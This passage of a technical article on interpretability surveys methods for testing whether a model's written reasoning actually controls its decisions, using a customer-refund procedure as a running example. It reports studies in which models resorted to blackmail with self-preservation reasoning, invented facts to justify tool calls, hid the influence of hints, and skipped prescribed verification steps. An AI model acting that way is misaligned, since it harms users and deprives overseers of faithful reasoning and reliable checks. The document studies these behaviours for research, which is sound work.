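| | Written steps from the valid customer's run | Written steps from the invalid customer's run |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credentials | 0 | 1.0 |
| Invalid credentials | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Changing both raises the refusal rate from 0 to 1.0, which is the total effect of X. Changing only the credentials gives the direct effect, 0.9. Changing only the written steps gives an indirect effect of 1.0 if the credentials are valid and 0.1 if they are not.

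*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) traces these definitions to Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001, and notes that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Here that holds only for the smaller indirect effect (0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0). A tester who reported only the 0.1 would conclude that the written steps hardly matter, although changing them is enough to make the model refuse a valid customer. Either route is sufficient on its own here, so all four rates are worth reporting.

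The effects in the table are "natural", because each text comes from one of the two customers' runs. A "controlled" direct effect instead keeps the intermediate variable at the same value for everyone, as *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) explains. For example, a tester could insert "pass" and "continue" into every run and compare the refusal rates of valid and invalid customers.

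### Editing and deleting sentences

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) report an early set of text interventions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue.

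The results depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. It also raised accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, whereas accuracy on the easiest science questions was 96% with or without it. The reasoning tended to influence the answer more when the model needed it to answer correctly, though not always. On a set of logic questions, it had the second-largest influence on the answer but improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

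By this standard, the identity check probably doesn't have to go through the text. Comparing two account numbers is easy, so a model may well do it without using what it wrote.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model extra forward passes but no content. Accuracy did not improve, so for that model the benefit of writing out steps came from what the steps contained. The model dates from 2023 and lacked today's reasoning training, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

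If an edit leaves the outcome unchanged, the edited sentence may have had no effect on the model's reasoning, or the model may have corrected the error. The tester can tell which by reading what the model writes next. If it writes "Wait, the account number does match", the edit did affect the reasoning.

An edit may also introduce text that the model would never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared handwritten insertions with sentences that the model itself produced when resampled from the same point. The test used a scenario in which language models sometimes resort to blackmail, and the inserted sentences expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. The handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next lines of reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the resampled ones. The final outcome differed more, as handwritten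 sentences barely changed the blackmail rate while some kinds of resampled sentence reduced it to zero.

The network computes the same activations for the same text, whoever wrote it. But a tester's wording may fit the context less well than the model's own, so a tester who has to edit a verdict should copy the model's phrasing from a run in which the check failed.

Another weakness of deleting a sentence is that the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues define a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep its content from reappearing. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation stopped reappearing after about one to four interventions and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect once their content was permanently removed.

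Macar and colleagues measure the effect of removing content completely by using only the runs in which it never returns. This selection can distort the result. Suppose a tester deletes the identity verdict and the model writes it again in 90 of 100 runs. In most of the other ten, the model may have found another reason to refuse, so their outcomes would reflect that reason as well as the missing verdict.

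### Resampling

Resampling avoids handwritten text. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, with an average of 144 sentences per solution. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. They then compared the final answers from the first group with those from the continuations in the second group where the model had replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning.

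Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, had more effect than calculations and recalled facts. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, calculations appeared most important. Both results can hold because a calculation can be necessary for the answer and still follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan. In the refund procedure, "First I'll check the customer's identity" might therefore have more effect than the later step that compares account numbers.

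In one of their cases, a written check changed the result. The model was asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three binary digits. At sentence 13 the model began converting the number to decimal instead, which led it to the correct answer. Expected accuracy had been falling until that sentence and then rose sharply.

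Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including everything it causes the model to write later. Resampling also can't test a verdict that never varies. If the model writes "pass" in all 100 continuations for a valid customer, there is no "fail" to compare it with, so the tester has to edit the verdict.

### Changing activations while keeping the text

Bogdan and colleagues estimated direct effects by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the probabilities of later tokens changed. These estimates agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, since blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects. Blocking attention also removes everything the network stored at those positions, so it can't separate the effect of the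 written word "pass" from that of a verdict in the activations above it.

An interchange intervention can help test whether the outcome depends only on the written words or also on other information in the activations, if both runs contain the same words. Suppose the base customer has valid credentials and the model writes "pass". The source customer has invalid credentials, but the tester inserts the same sentences, including "pass". The tester then copies the activation at "pass" from the source run into the base run and keeps every later word of the reasoning unchanged. If the base run now ends in a refusal, the outcome depends on information the words don't contain. If the outcome stays the same, the network may rely on the words, or it may hold the relevant information at another site.

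Researchers need to measure the outcome as well as the next few words. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model puzzles with several candidate answers. Within a single chain of thought, they copied the layer 20 activation from just before the model named one candidate to just before it named another. The next name changed to match the copied activation in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the activation came from a random position. The eventual answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. They describe this experiment as exploratory, but it shows how a site can control what the model writes next while hardly affecting its conclusion.

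| Intervention | What a changed outcome shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a sentence | the outcome can depend on its words | without a change, whether the model ignored or corrected the edit, or the wording was unnatural |
| Delete a sentence | the sentence or its position matters | whether the model restored the content later |
| Resample from a sentence | the model's own alternatives lead to different outcomes | which later steps carry the effect |
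| Patch activations, keep the text | the outcome depends on more than the words | whether the words matter too |

### Graphs built from reasoning traces

Several papers from 2026 turn whole chains of thought into graphs. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits the text into steps and marks which steps depend on which, producing graphs with branches, merges and returns to earlier points. The arrows in these graphs, like those in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, describe how the steps relate to each other in the text. If the model writes "The check passed, so I can reply", both methods may draw an arrow from the check to the reply, even if the network would also have replied after a failed check.

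*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to a causal model. Its method, AttriCoT, intervenes on parts of the text and fits an equation for each part that predicts the part's log probability from the parts before it. By default, the method leaves out one part at a time, and the equations are linear. The paper lists both as limitations, and they are serious for control flow.

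Suppose a reply's log probability is about 0 when the text contains both a passed identity check and a passed draft, and −5 in the other three cases. A linear equation that fits those three cases has to give each check an effect of zero, so it also predicts −5 when both are present. Leaving out one part at a time fails when the text contains the same verdict twice, because removing either copy changes nothing and both appear irrelevant.

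### Does the decision come before the reasoning?

If the network makes a decision before it writes the steps, the steps may report that decision without influencing it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning, and had another language model predict the answer from the text alone.

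On MMLU-Redux, which consists largely of recall questions, the probes could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions, predictions from the probes and from the text improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these rates, with 0 meaning they were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

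Decisions about actions may be detectable even earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two smaller reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a software tool. A probe on the activations just before the first word of reasoning separated the two outcomes with a score above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the right choice often depends on whether the prompt includes a suitable tool, and the probe may partly detect that. Likewise, a probe that predicts a refusal from the refund request may be detecting a credential mismatch that the network has not yet used.

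Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also took the average difference between activations before tool calls and before other responses, and added or subtracted it to push the model towards or away from a call. At the greatest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while a direction from an unrelated task reversed none. The direction affects the decision, but they applied it during the reasoning as well as before it, so the experiment can't show that the model had decided before it began reasoning. On one benchmark, the push towards a tool call reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning and 29% without. This suggests that some of the effect went through the written reasoning, although reasoning also gave the intervention more tokens to act on.

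A probe for the final answer can also succeed by detecting the name the model is about to write, since the activations just before a name must contain what is needed to produce it. To distinguish the final answer from the next name, Han and colleagues examined positions where the model was about to name a wrong candidate. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe identified the next name 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1%, close to the chance rate of 18.6%. In a refund case, an apparent early decision to refuse might only mean that the next sentence mentions refusal.

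Han and colleagues found the reverse in another setting. When Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to recover than the next option mentioned, and their probe could often recover it before the model had named any option. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed. They tried to determine which difference was responsible but could not, because some probes did not train properly.

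Other evidence supports a role for the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. A probe correctly identified which of five kinds of situation the model faced about half the time before the reasoning, and about a third of the time by the end. The paper interprets this, together with the results of its probes for the decision, as evidence that the model recognises the situation at once and uses the reasoning to work out what to do. In the refund procedure, the model could plausibly compare the credentials as it reads and work out the consequences in writing.

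### What a written check establishes

A written check shows that the model stated a verdict, but the verdict may be uninformative. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether proposed answers were valid. It answered yes in all 1,200 trials, although the correct answer was no in half of them. A probe on its activations gave the right verdict 89.8% of the time. If such a model checked refund replies, it would always write "pass", and an internal verdict that could have stopped a bad reply would have no effect. The model is tiny by current standards, so the result shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

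*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes an intermediate case in small networks trained on synthetic problems. Their activations differed between consistent and inconsistent steps, and this difference appeared in the output as uncertainty about the next token. A network can therefore, in some sense, check its work without writing out a verification step.

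Adding a written check often changes answers, but not always for the better. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a test that appended "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished chains of thought, using 40 questions per benchmark. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 10% to 62.5% for Qwen 3.5 9B. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0% to 40% on the same questions but fell from 87.5% to 65% on a set of logic problems. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so scores of 0% and 10% are well below chance, and part of the gain may come from answers that were missing or unreadable before the check was added.

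The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that self-correction can turn correct answers into wrong ones, and warns that a model's check of its own work may have the same blind spots as the work itself. A verdict can therefore influence the outcome even when it is inaccurate, and testing its accuracy requires drafts of known quality.

### Stated branches

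When a model writes "The purchase is 45 days old, so I'll escalate", the text contains a condition and the branch that follows from it, but this does not show that the condition selected the branch. In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asked to hear a song, but the only tool could set the volume. Without intervention, Qwen3-4B wrote that it had no way to play music and declined. When an intervention pushed it towards a tool call, it again wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume, but then set the volume to 100. On the same benchmark, there were 58 cases in which the push led Qwen3-4B to call a tool and the two language models judging the texts agreed on how the reasoning had changed. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts or intentions that supported the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

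The text may also omit the condition that actually selected the branch. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint. They then moved the first sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

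In the graph, X affected Y through the written steps, although no step stated the cause. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning, so the hint may have worked partly by discouraging the model from reconsidering. Similarly, an angry message in a refund case could make the reasoning favor escalation, even though the text cites only the age of the purchase. A tester should therefore vary the customer's tone as well as the stated age. If changing "45 days" to "10 days" in the written reasoning doesn't change the branch, the tester should also change the date in the request, because the network may have read the age there.

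### Visible retries

A second draft in the text is strong evidence that the model repeated a step, since the tokens are there, but weaker evidence that a failed check caused the repetition. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction in the layer 10 activations that makes a reasoning model backtrack when researchers add it as the model writes. Backtracking can therefore start without a new error in the text. The direction works even when researchers derive it from the base model, the version before reasoning training, although adding it to the base model never makes that model backtrack.

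In ordinary use, backtracking seems related to uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues compared the 215 of 522 answers in which their probe was at least 90% confident throughout with the rest. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps in the confident answers and 4.5% in the others. But they found no consistent change in the probe's confidence within ten steps of such a moment. The text and the internal confidence are related over a whole answer, but this doesn't show that a particular failed verdict led to a particular redraft.

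A tester can examine that link by changing a written "fail" to "pass" before the second draft begins. If the model still redrafts, either the written verdict does not control whether it redrafts or the model has detected the edit. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a related intervention, which inserts a sentence declaring the matter settled just as a model starts to recheck its work. Firm wording reliably ended the recheck, but weak wording could trigger repeated attempts. The result therefore depends on the wording, so a tester should try several versions of "pass".

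A model can revise its answer without writing out a retry. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in vectors instead of words. In 32% of cases, a model favoured one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats these steps as variables in a causal model and intervenes on them, so the kind of causal graph used for written reasoning can also represent steps that aren't written in words.

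### Stopping

A run can stop in two ways that look alike in the text. The refund procedure ends when a check fails, and the reasoning ends when the model writes its closing marker. After a check fails, the model may keep reasoning about how to phrase the refusal. It may also close its reasoning before carrying out every check.

Reasoning models often keep writing steps well after their answer has settled. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each answer after every written step. In several families of reasoning models, they found that passing guesses gave way sharply to a stable answer, often within a single step. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance. A check written after that point is unlikely to act as a gate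 in that run, though editing its result to "fail" might still have changed the answer.

*SyncThink* (2026) found a similar delay in the closing marker. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy levelled off after about 60% of the reasoning, but the marker still ranked only around 1,000th among the possible next tokens. The marker is a poor site for a halt flag because it can remain improbable long after the model could have stopped.

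When a model stops can also depend on text outside the procedure. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) had a model continue the same almost finished chains of thought with and without a long stretch of additional text in the prompt. With the added text, 46% of continuations reached the end, compared with 21% without it, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became rarer. A refund model with a long conversation history might therefore skip a final check that it would have written out after a short one.

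When a model writes "fail", refuses and produces no draft, the text is consistent with an early exit. To show that the verdict caused the stop, a tester would change "fail" to "pass" and see whether the model goes on to the age check. Even if it does, the network may have computed steps in the original run that it didn't write down. For example, it may have computed that the purchase was recent while reading the request, as in the selecting version of the halt-flag model. Only an intervention on its activations could reveal this.

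## Testing a network against the modelled procedure

Interventions can show how a network follows the refund procedure only if the network does follow it. Testing therefore starts by checking the network's behaviour on cases that lead to each of the six outcomes.

### How often models follow procedures

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more than 2,000 tasks, each with a standard operating procedure for work such as vetting businesses or classifying dangerous goods. The best model averaged 72.4%, and the best result on each procedure ranged from under 60% to 100%. These rates measure only final answers, and they are out of date for the strongest systems because the newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.5.

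In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) recorded which tools agents called on 13 of the same procedures. They used four open-weight models, from Ministral 3 8B to Kimi K2.5. With the whole procedure in the prompt, between 76% and 95% of runs called at least half of the expected tools. On the procedure for vetting businesses, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that used none of the prescribed verification tools. For Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four, the figure was 48%.

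Even these adherence rates are based on a lenient criterion. An agent counts as adherent if it calls at least half the expected tools, regardless of the order of the calls, their parameters or whether it used the results. When Schabert and Peters required calls to every expected tool, adherence was 87% for GLM 5 and 89% for Kimi K2.5.

More precise instructions raise accuracy but can also make shortcuts easier. When Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with explicit requirements, tool names and thresholds, DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy rose from 61% to 83%. The share of its correct answers that came from non-adherent runs also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the model could now infer some answers without calling the tools.

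They also had a server release the procedure one step at a time, which raised adherence to between 95% and 99%. This may work well for a business, but it is poorly suited to an internal test because the record of progress is outside the network, as with Agent-C. For the refund test, the model should receive all the instructions at once.

Agents often seem to get steps in the wrong order. In *AgentLTL* (2026), most violations concerned the sequence of tool calls, and some agents stopped too early or got stuck in unproductive loops. *MANTRA* (2026) reports that none of six models reached very high compliance on 285 tasks, each run five times. One recurring fault was writing data too early, as an agent would if it changed a customer's record before finishing the checks.

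Branching alone may be less of an obstacle. In SOP-Bench, the average success rate was 84% on a procedure with 28 steps and 12 decision points, but 28% on one with only 8 steps and 2 decision points. The second procedure offers 26 tools, and removing the 20 irrelevant ones raised one model's success rate from 21% to 37%. As Nandi and colleagues acknowledge, the two procedures differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branching.

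Agents can also lose marks on a benchmark for following the procedure. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse procedure because a faulty barcode tool meant that following it faithfully gave the wrong answer in 41% of cases. If the same fault was present when Nandi and colleagues ran their tests, a faithful agent could have scored at most 59%, which is lower than the 69% their best agent scored.

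### Choosing the refund cases

Li and colleagues built the cases in the AgentOrca benchmark, since renamed SOPBench, by varying which of an action's conditions held, so that some cases met all of them and others failed just one. The seven models they tested had pass rates from 31% to 69%, though these figures are now mainly of historical interest. For the refund procedure, a tester could likewise collect 100 cases for each outcome, including customers who fail only the identity check and customers who fail only the age check. Some customers should also try to talk the model out of a check, since Li and colleagues found that persuasion lowered compliance.

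The cases must also separate the procedure's conditions from other features of the request. If every customer with invalid credentials is also angry, a site that represents whether the customer is angry could pass every test for I. This is a practical version of the problem in *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, where two inputs are always equal. Including angry customers with valid credentials and polite ones with invalid credentials would expose the mistake.

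Finally, the tester needs to decide what to do with cases the network gets wrong. *Bucketing the Good Apples* recommends keeping only correct cases, so that the network's errors do not count as errors in the explanation. The tester should then report how many cases remain. If the network escalates only 60 of 100 old purchases, even a perfect internal result applies only to those 60.

### Interventions and predictions

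The test below uses three customers. Mia has valid credentials, her purchase is 10 days old, and her first draft passes. Tom and Eva have invalid credentials. Tom's purchase is 10 days old and Eva's is 45 days old.

| Base run | Change | Source of the new value | Predicted result | Rival that this result excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, sent draft 1 | I from 1 to 0 | a refused customer | refuse | the network replies whatever the identity check finds |
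| Mia, sent draft 1 | G from 1 to 0 | an escalated customer | escalate | every failed check leads to the same ending |
| Mia, sent draft 1 | V1 from 1 to 0 | a case handed over after three failed drafts | a second draft; then draft 2, draft 3 or a handover, depending on later verdicts | the network sends the first draft whatever the verdict |
| Eva, refused | V1 to 1, and separately to 0 | a passed draft; a failed draft | refuse both times | a verdict can override an earlier stop |
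| Eva, refused | I from 0 to 1 | a customer who was sent draft 1 | escalate | the site holds the source's finished outcome |
| Tom, refused | I from 0 to 1 | an escalated customer | a first draft, then its check | a feature such as tone, not identity, controls the refusal |

The first two changes cannot distinguish a check from a finished outcome, because the predicted outcome in each is the same as the source's. Restoring Eva's identity can distinguish them. She should then be escalated because her purchase is too old, whereas her original run ended in refusal and the source customer received a draft. If Eva also receives a draft, the site probably holds the finished outcome. If she is still refused, the network may be ignoring the site, or it may have compared the credentials again at a later position.

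The tester must make these changes before the model starts its reply, then let it write the whole reply. Otherwise, words from the original refusal could keep the model refusing even after its identity check has changed.

Changing Eva's verdict is informative only if a change at the same site alters Mia's outcome, because Eva would still be refused if the network didn't use that site. Active and inactive cases therefore need separate scores. The site must also be at a position that both runs contain, since Eva's run has no draft.

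A network could pass all six tests whether it skipped Eva's age check or computed the result without using it. Distinguishing these cases requires the further test described for the halt-flag model.

High scores on individual tests can also hide failures of the procedure as a whole. If each of the six tests succeeds in 90% of cases and the failures are independent, all six succeed in only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of cases.

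### Controls

One control repeats each swap with a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions. Its score need not be close to zero. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis measured such baselines on several tasks from a standard interpretability benchmark:

| Task and variable | Score without a meaningful intervention |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions: position of the correct option | about 33% with a random subspace |
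| Facts about cities: continent, country or language | 50% to 62% with a random subspace |
| Completing a sentence with one of two names: identity of the repeated name | 100% with no change at all |

The last score is 100% because changing that variable never changes which name the model should give. An IIA of 0.60 could therefore be strong evidence on the first task and almost no evidence on the second.

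Another control tests whether the site for I also carries other variables. The tester copies the activations at that site into Mia's run from the run of a customer who also has valid credentials but whose purchase is too old. Both customers have I = 1, so Mia's outcome should not change. If she is escalated, the site also carries the result of the age check.

The tester can also train an alignment in which refusals depend on a variable that the procedure does not contain, such as whether the customer's name has an even number of letters. If this search finds a site with a high IIA, the search method is flexible enough to support false explanations, and its success with I is weaker evidence that the network represents I.

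### What the score reads

IIA uses the high-level model only to obtain a predicted output and does not examine its variables, mechanisms or arrows. The first refund model and the halt-flag model predict the same results for all six changes in the table, so a perfect score would support them equally, although only one skips steps. IIA also cannot establish the order of two steps when both orders give the same predictions.

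Muratore and Mathis conclude that researchers don't always need a complete algorithm to find a variable. They replace it with a "semantic program", which consists of a list of the answers the variable can produce and a rule for what the answer should be after a swap. When the variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the list contains the four option labels, and the rule is that the base run takes the source's position.

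Suppose the answers are "refuse", "escalate" and "draft", and the network gives them probabilities of 0.56, 0.16 and 0.08. These add up to 0.80, so the three answers cover 80% of the network's output probability. Dividing each probability by 0.80 gives what the paper calls the reading, here 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Training then looks for a subspace that, when swapped, changes the base's reading as the rule requires.

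Some variables matter only in some runs. For these, Muratore and Mathis use a gated rule:

target = γ · (source's reading) + (1 − γ) · (base's reading)

The gate γ is 1 if the variable matters in the base run and 0 otherwise. For V1, γ would be 1 in Mia's run, so her reading should change to the source's, and 0 in Eva's, so her reading should stay the same.

This saves less work for a procedure than for a multiple-choice question. To set γ for V1, the tester has to know whether the base run reaches the first verdict, which depends on the identity and age checks. Setting the gate therefore means specifying part of the control flow. Restoring Eva's identity requires specifying even more, because the right result is neither her own outcome nor the source's. The method allows a table that gives a target for each combination of values, but for the refund procedure that table would amount to the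 mechanism for O.

The method works about as well as DAS, the usual way to train a rotation for alignment search. On the main tasks, its best-layer scores equalled or exceeded those of DAS in all but two comparisons. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same amount of data and training on one task, the methods performed about equally.

They used the gated rule only for the questions about cities, where swapping the continent should change the answer only if the question asks about the continent. The method scored below DAS in all six comparisons on these questions. They attribute this to uncertain readings, since the network's top answer for the continent was correct on only 43.8% of prompts. These results are weak evidence about whether a gated rule would work for a procedure, where the network itself must determine which checks matter.

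Taking the targets from the network helps when the network is wrong. On science questions, Muratore and Mathis examined 111 swaps in which the network had answered the source question incorrectly. A subspace trained on the network's own readings reproduced the network's answer in 85.9% of them, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. If the refund model misclassifies invalid credentials as valid, a swap moves the mistaken value, I = 1, so labelling that run I = 0 would make a working site look faulty.

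They also tested whether the alignments still worked when the wording changed. Alignments trained on questions with capital letters as labels worked perfectly with lower-case letters. When the base question had numbered options, only 45% to 49% of swaps succeeded, although the network answered 95% of such questions correctly. The network evidently doesn't rely on the aligned site alone when the options have numbers. A tester should therefore repeat the refund tests with "accept" and "reject" in place of "pass" and "fail".

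### False passes through unrelated directions

An alignment can pass every swap even if the network never uses the variable the alignment is meant to identify. The following small example shows how.

A network computes its verdict on a draft outside the tested site, as a number w that is ½ for a good draft and −½ for a bad one. The tested site contains two other numbers, a and b. The value of a is 1 for a good draft and 0 for a bad one, but no later layer uses it. The value of b is 0 in ordinary runs. The network sends the draft if w + b is above zero and otherwise writes another.

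An alignment map can describe this site with two new coordinates:

z1 = a, z2 = b − a

To return to the original numbers, set a = z1 and b = z1 + z2. Now align V1 with z1, and swap it from a run with a bad draft into a run with a good one:

1. In the base run, a = 1 and b = 0, so z1 = 1 and z2 = −1.
2. The source has z1 = 0. After the swap, z1 = 0 and z2 = −1.
3. Translating back gives a = 0 and b = −1.
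4. The network computes w + b = ½ − 1 = −½ and writes another draft.

The opposite swap makes b = 1, and the network sends the bad draft. Swaps between two good drafts or between two bad drafts change nothing. The IIA is therefore 1, although the network never reads a. The alignment map has turned a difference in a into a change in b.

*Parasite Features* gives a general account of such cases. One direction in the activations separates the inputs into two groups, and another changes the output. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can connect the two directions if the groups are far enough apart, the inputs within each group are close enough together, and the activations are not too close to the threshold at which the output changes. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions, so restricting the search to rotations reduces the risk but does not remove it.

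The researchers first tested an obviously false claim about English, that the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They trained alignments in the language model pythia-1b to make gender have this effect. Ordinary rotations worked to some extent, but a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions, had a much stronger effect.

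Their second result was more worrying because the claim being tested was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. The researchers looked for this carried digit in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of two-digit additions. Rotations could not align it reliably, but the more flexible map could. The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map had found, to test whether the network used them. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact network and an average of 99.12% after removing random dimensions. Swapping the values in the two dimensions could control the answer, but the dimensions contributed almost nothing to ordinary addition.

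Removing a site is a useful control for the refund procedure too. If the site controls redrafting, removing it should disrupt the decision more than removing a random subspace of the same size. A small effect isn't conclusive, because *Parasite Features* notes that networks can compensate for missing components.

The researchers also moved activations to points across the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each. For the false explanations, the two groups of inputs were separated along one direction, but the output changed along another. For genuine subject-verb agreement, each group lay in the region that produced its own output. In the small example above, changing b alone would reverse the decision, while changing a alone would have no effect.

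Researchers dispute how much such results undermine causal abstraction. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described illusions that use a direction the network normally leaves inactive, like b in the example. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it uses parts of the activation that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* extends the concern to directions that are active in ordinary runs but serve some other purpose, so checking that an altered activation looks normal is not enough to rule out an illusion.

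### Maps that do the computation

Non-linear alignment maps make false passes even easier. According to *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if the map can be any invertible function, it can align any network with any algorithm.

The risk is the same as with a trained position selector that compares the customer's credentials itself. If the activation at some site differs for every request, a sufficiently flexible map could recover the request, compare the credentials and return the result as I. After a swap, it could produce an activation that makes the network refuse or continue, as the high-level model predicts.

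Networks may encode some variables non-linearly, and a search limited to linear maps could miss such a variable even if it controls the outcome. Muratore and Mathis nevertheless use only linear maps, because a successful non-linear alignment is weaker evidence than a linear one.

It is reasonable to start with rotations and allow more flexible maps only alongside stricter tests. One such test is to freeze the map and apply it to new customers, different wording and later attempts at the same check. Another is to train an equally flexible map on a network with random weights, as Wu and colleagues did for the price task. Neither test rules out every false explanation, but a map that has only memorised its training pairs is likely to fail on new ones.

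### What an intermediate score can hide

In practice, IIA is often well above the baseline but below 1. Such a score may mean the site is noisy, or that the explanation works on one branch and fails on another. *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a way to tell these cases apart. Like the method of Pîslar and colleagues, it involves searching for large groups of inputs within which nearly all swaps succeed in both directions.

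In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 small to compute

output = (P and Q) or R

where P, Q and R are each true half the time. They tested whether a site in layer 7 held the output and found an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs then fell into two groups. In one, "P and Q" was always false, so the output was simply R. In the other, "P and Q" was always true. The site appeared to hold R, which is enough to determine the output only in the first group.

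A short calculation supports this interpretation. If the site holds exactly R, a swap gives the predicted output whenever the source has R true, which happens half the time. When the source has R false, the swap works only if "P and Q" has the same value in both inputs. That value is false in three quarters of cases and true in one quarter, so the two inputs agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The expected IIA is

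0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81

This is close to the observed score. The researchers then gave "P and Q" its own variable and found a site that aligned with it almost perfectly. They concluded that the network computes the formula as written, rather than as "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which always gives the same output.

The refund procedure could produce a similar pattern if a tester aligned a site with the final outcome but the site held only V1. Swaps could work well between customers who reach the first verdict, but would fail between those customers and refused ones. Splitting the cases by I and G would show that the site is missing those gates.

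High scores within a group still need checking. *Bucketing the Good Apples* also tested whether Llama 3.1 8B has a separate subspace for the language of a city. IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Nearly all swaps within such a group replace a language with itself, so, as with the combined models, a site with no effect could score just as well. The paper rightly concludes that the subspace does not represent language in general. In the logic task, the group in which "P and Q" is true has the same weakness, because its output is always true.

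Another experiment gives stronger evidence of a partial explanation. Gemma 2 2B read lists of ten similar statements, such as who filled which container, and then had to retrieve one item. The hypothesis was that the network uses the statement's position in the list to do this. Swaps usually worked for the first three positions and the last one, but not for those in between. A tester should check whether swaps also work differently for a procedure's first and later attempts. The method has mainly been tested on explanations with a single variable, whereas the refund procedure has several that interact.

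### Calibrating on networks with a known algorithm

These problems make it hard to say how much evidence a high score provides. One way to check is to run the whole test on networks whose algorithm is already known and see how often its result is correct.

Some existing networks come close, but none contains a retry loop. The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand to compare pairs of shapes has a known algorithm but no early exit. *Parasite Features* describes a network with an extra neuron that records gender but has no outgoing connections, so any method that finds a causal role for that neuron is wrong. The logic network in *Bucketing the Good Apples* has something like a branch, since R matters only if "P and Q" is false. However, it learned from inputs and outputs alone, so the researchers knew the function but had no independent record of how the network computed it.

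Testers could build small networks for the refund procedure by setting the weights by hand or by compiling a program into them. A useful collection would include networks that:

- use each verdict to decide whether to redraft;
- store the verdicts but decide by another route;
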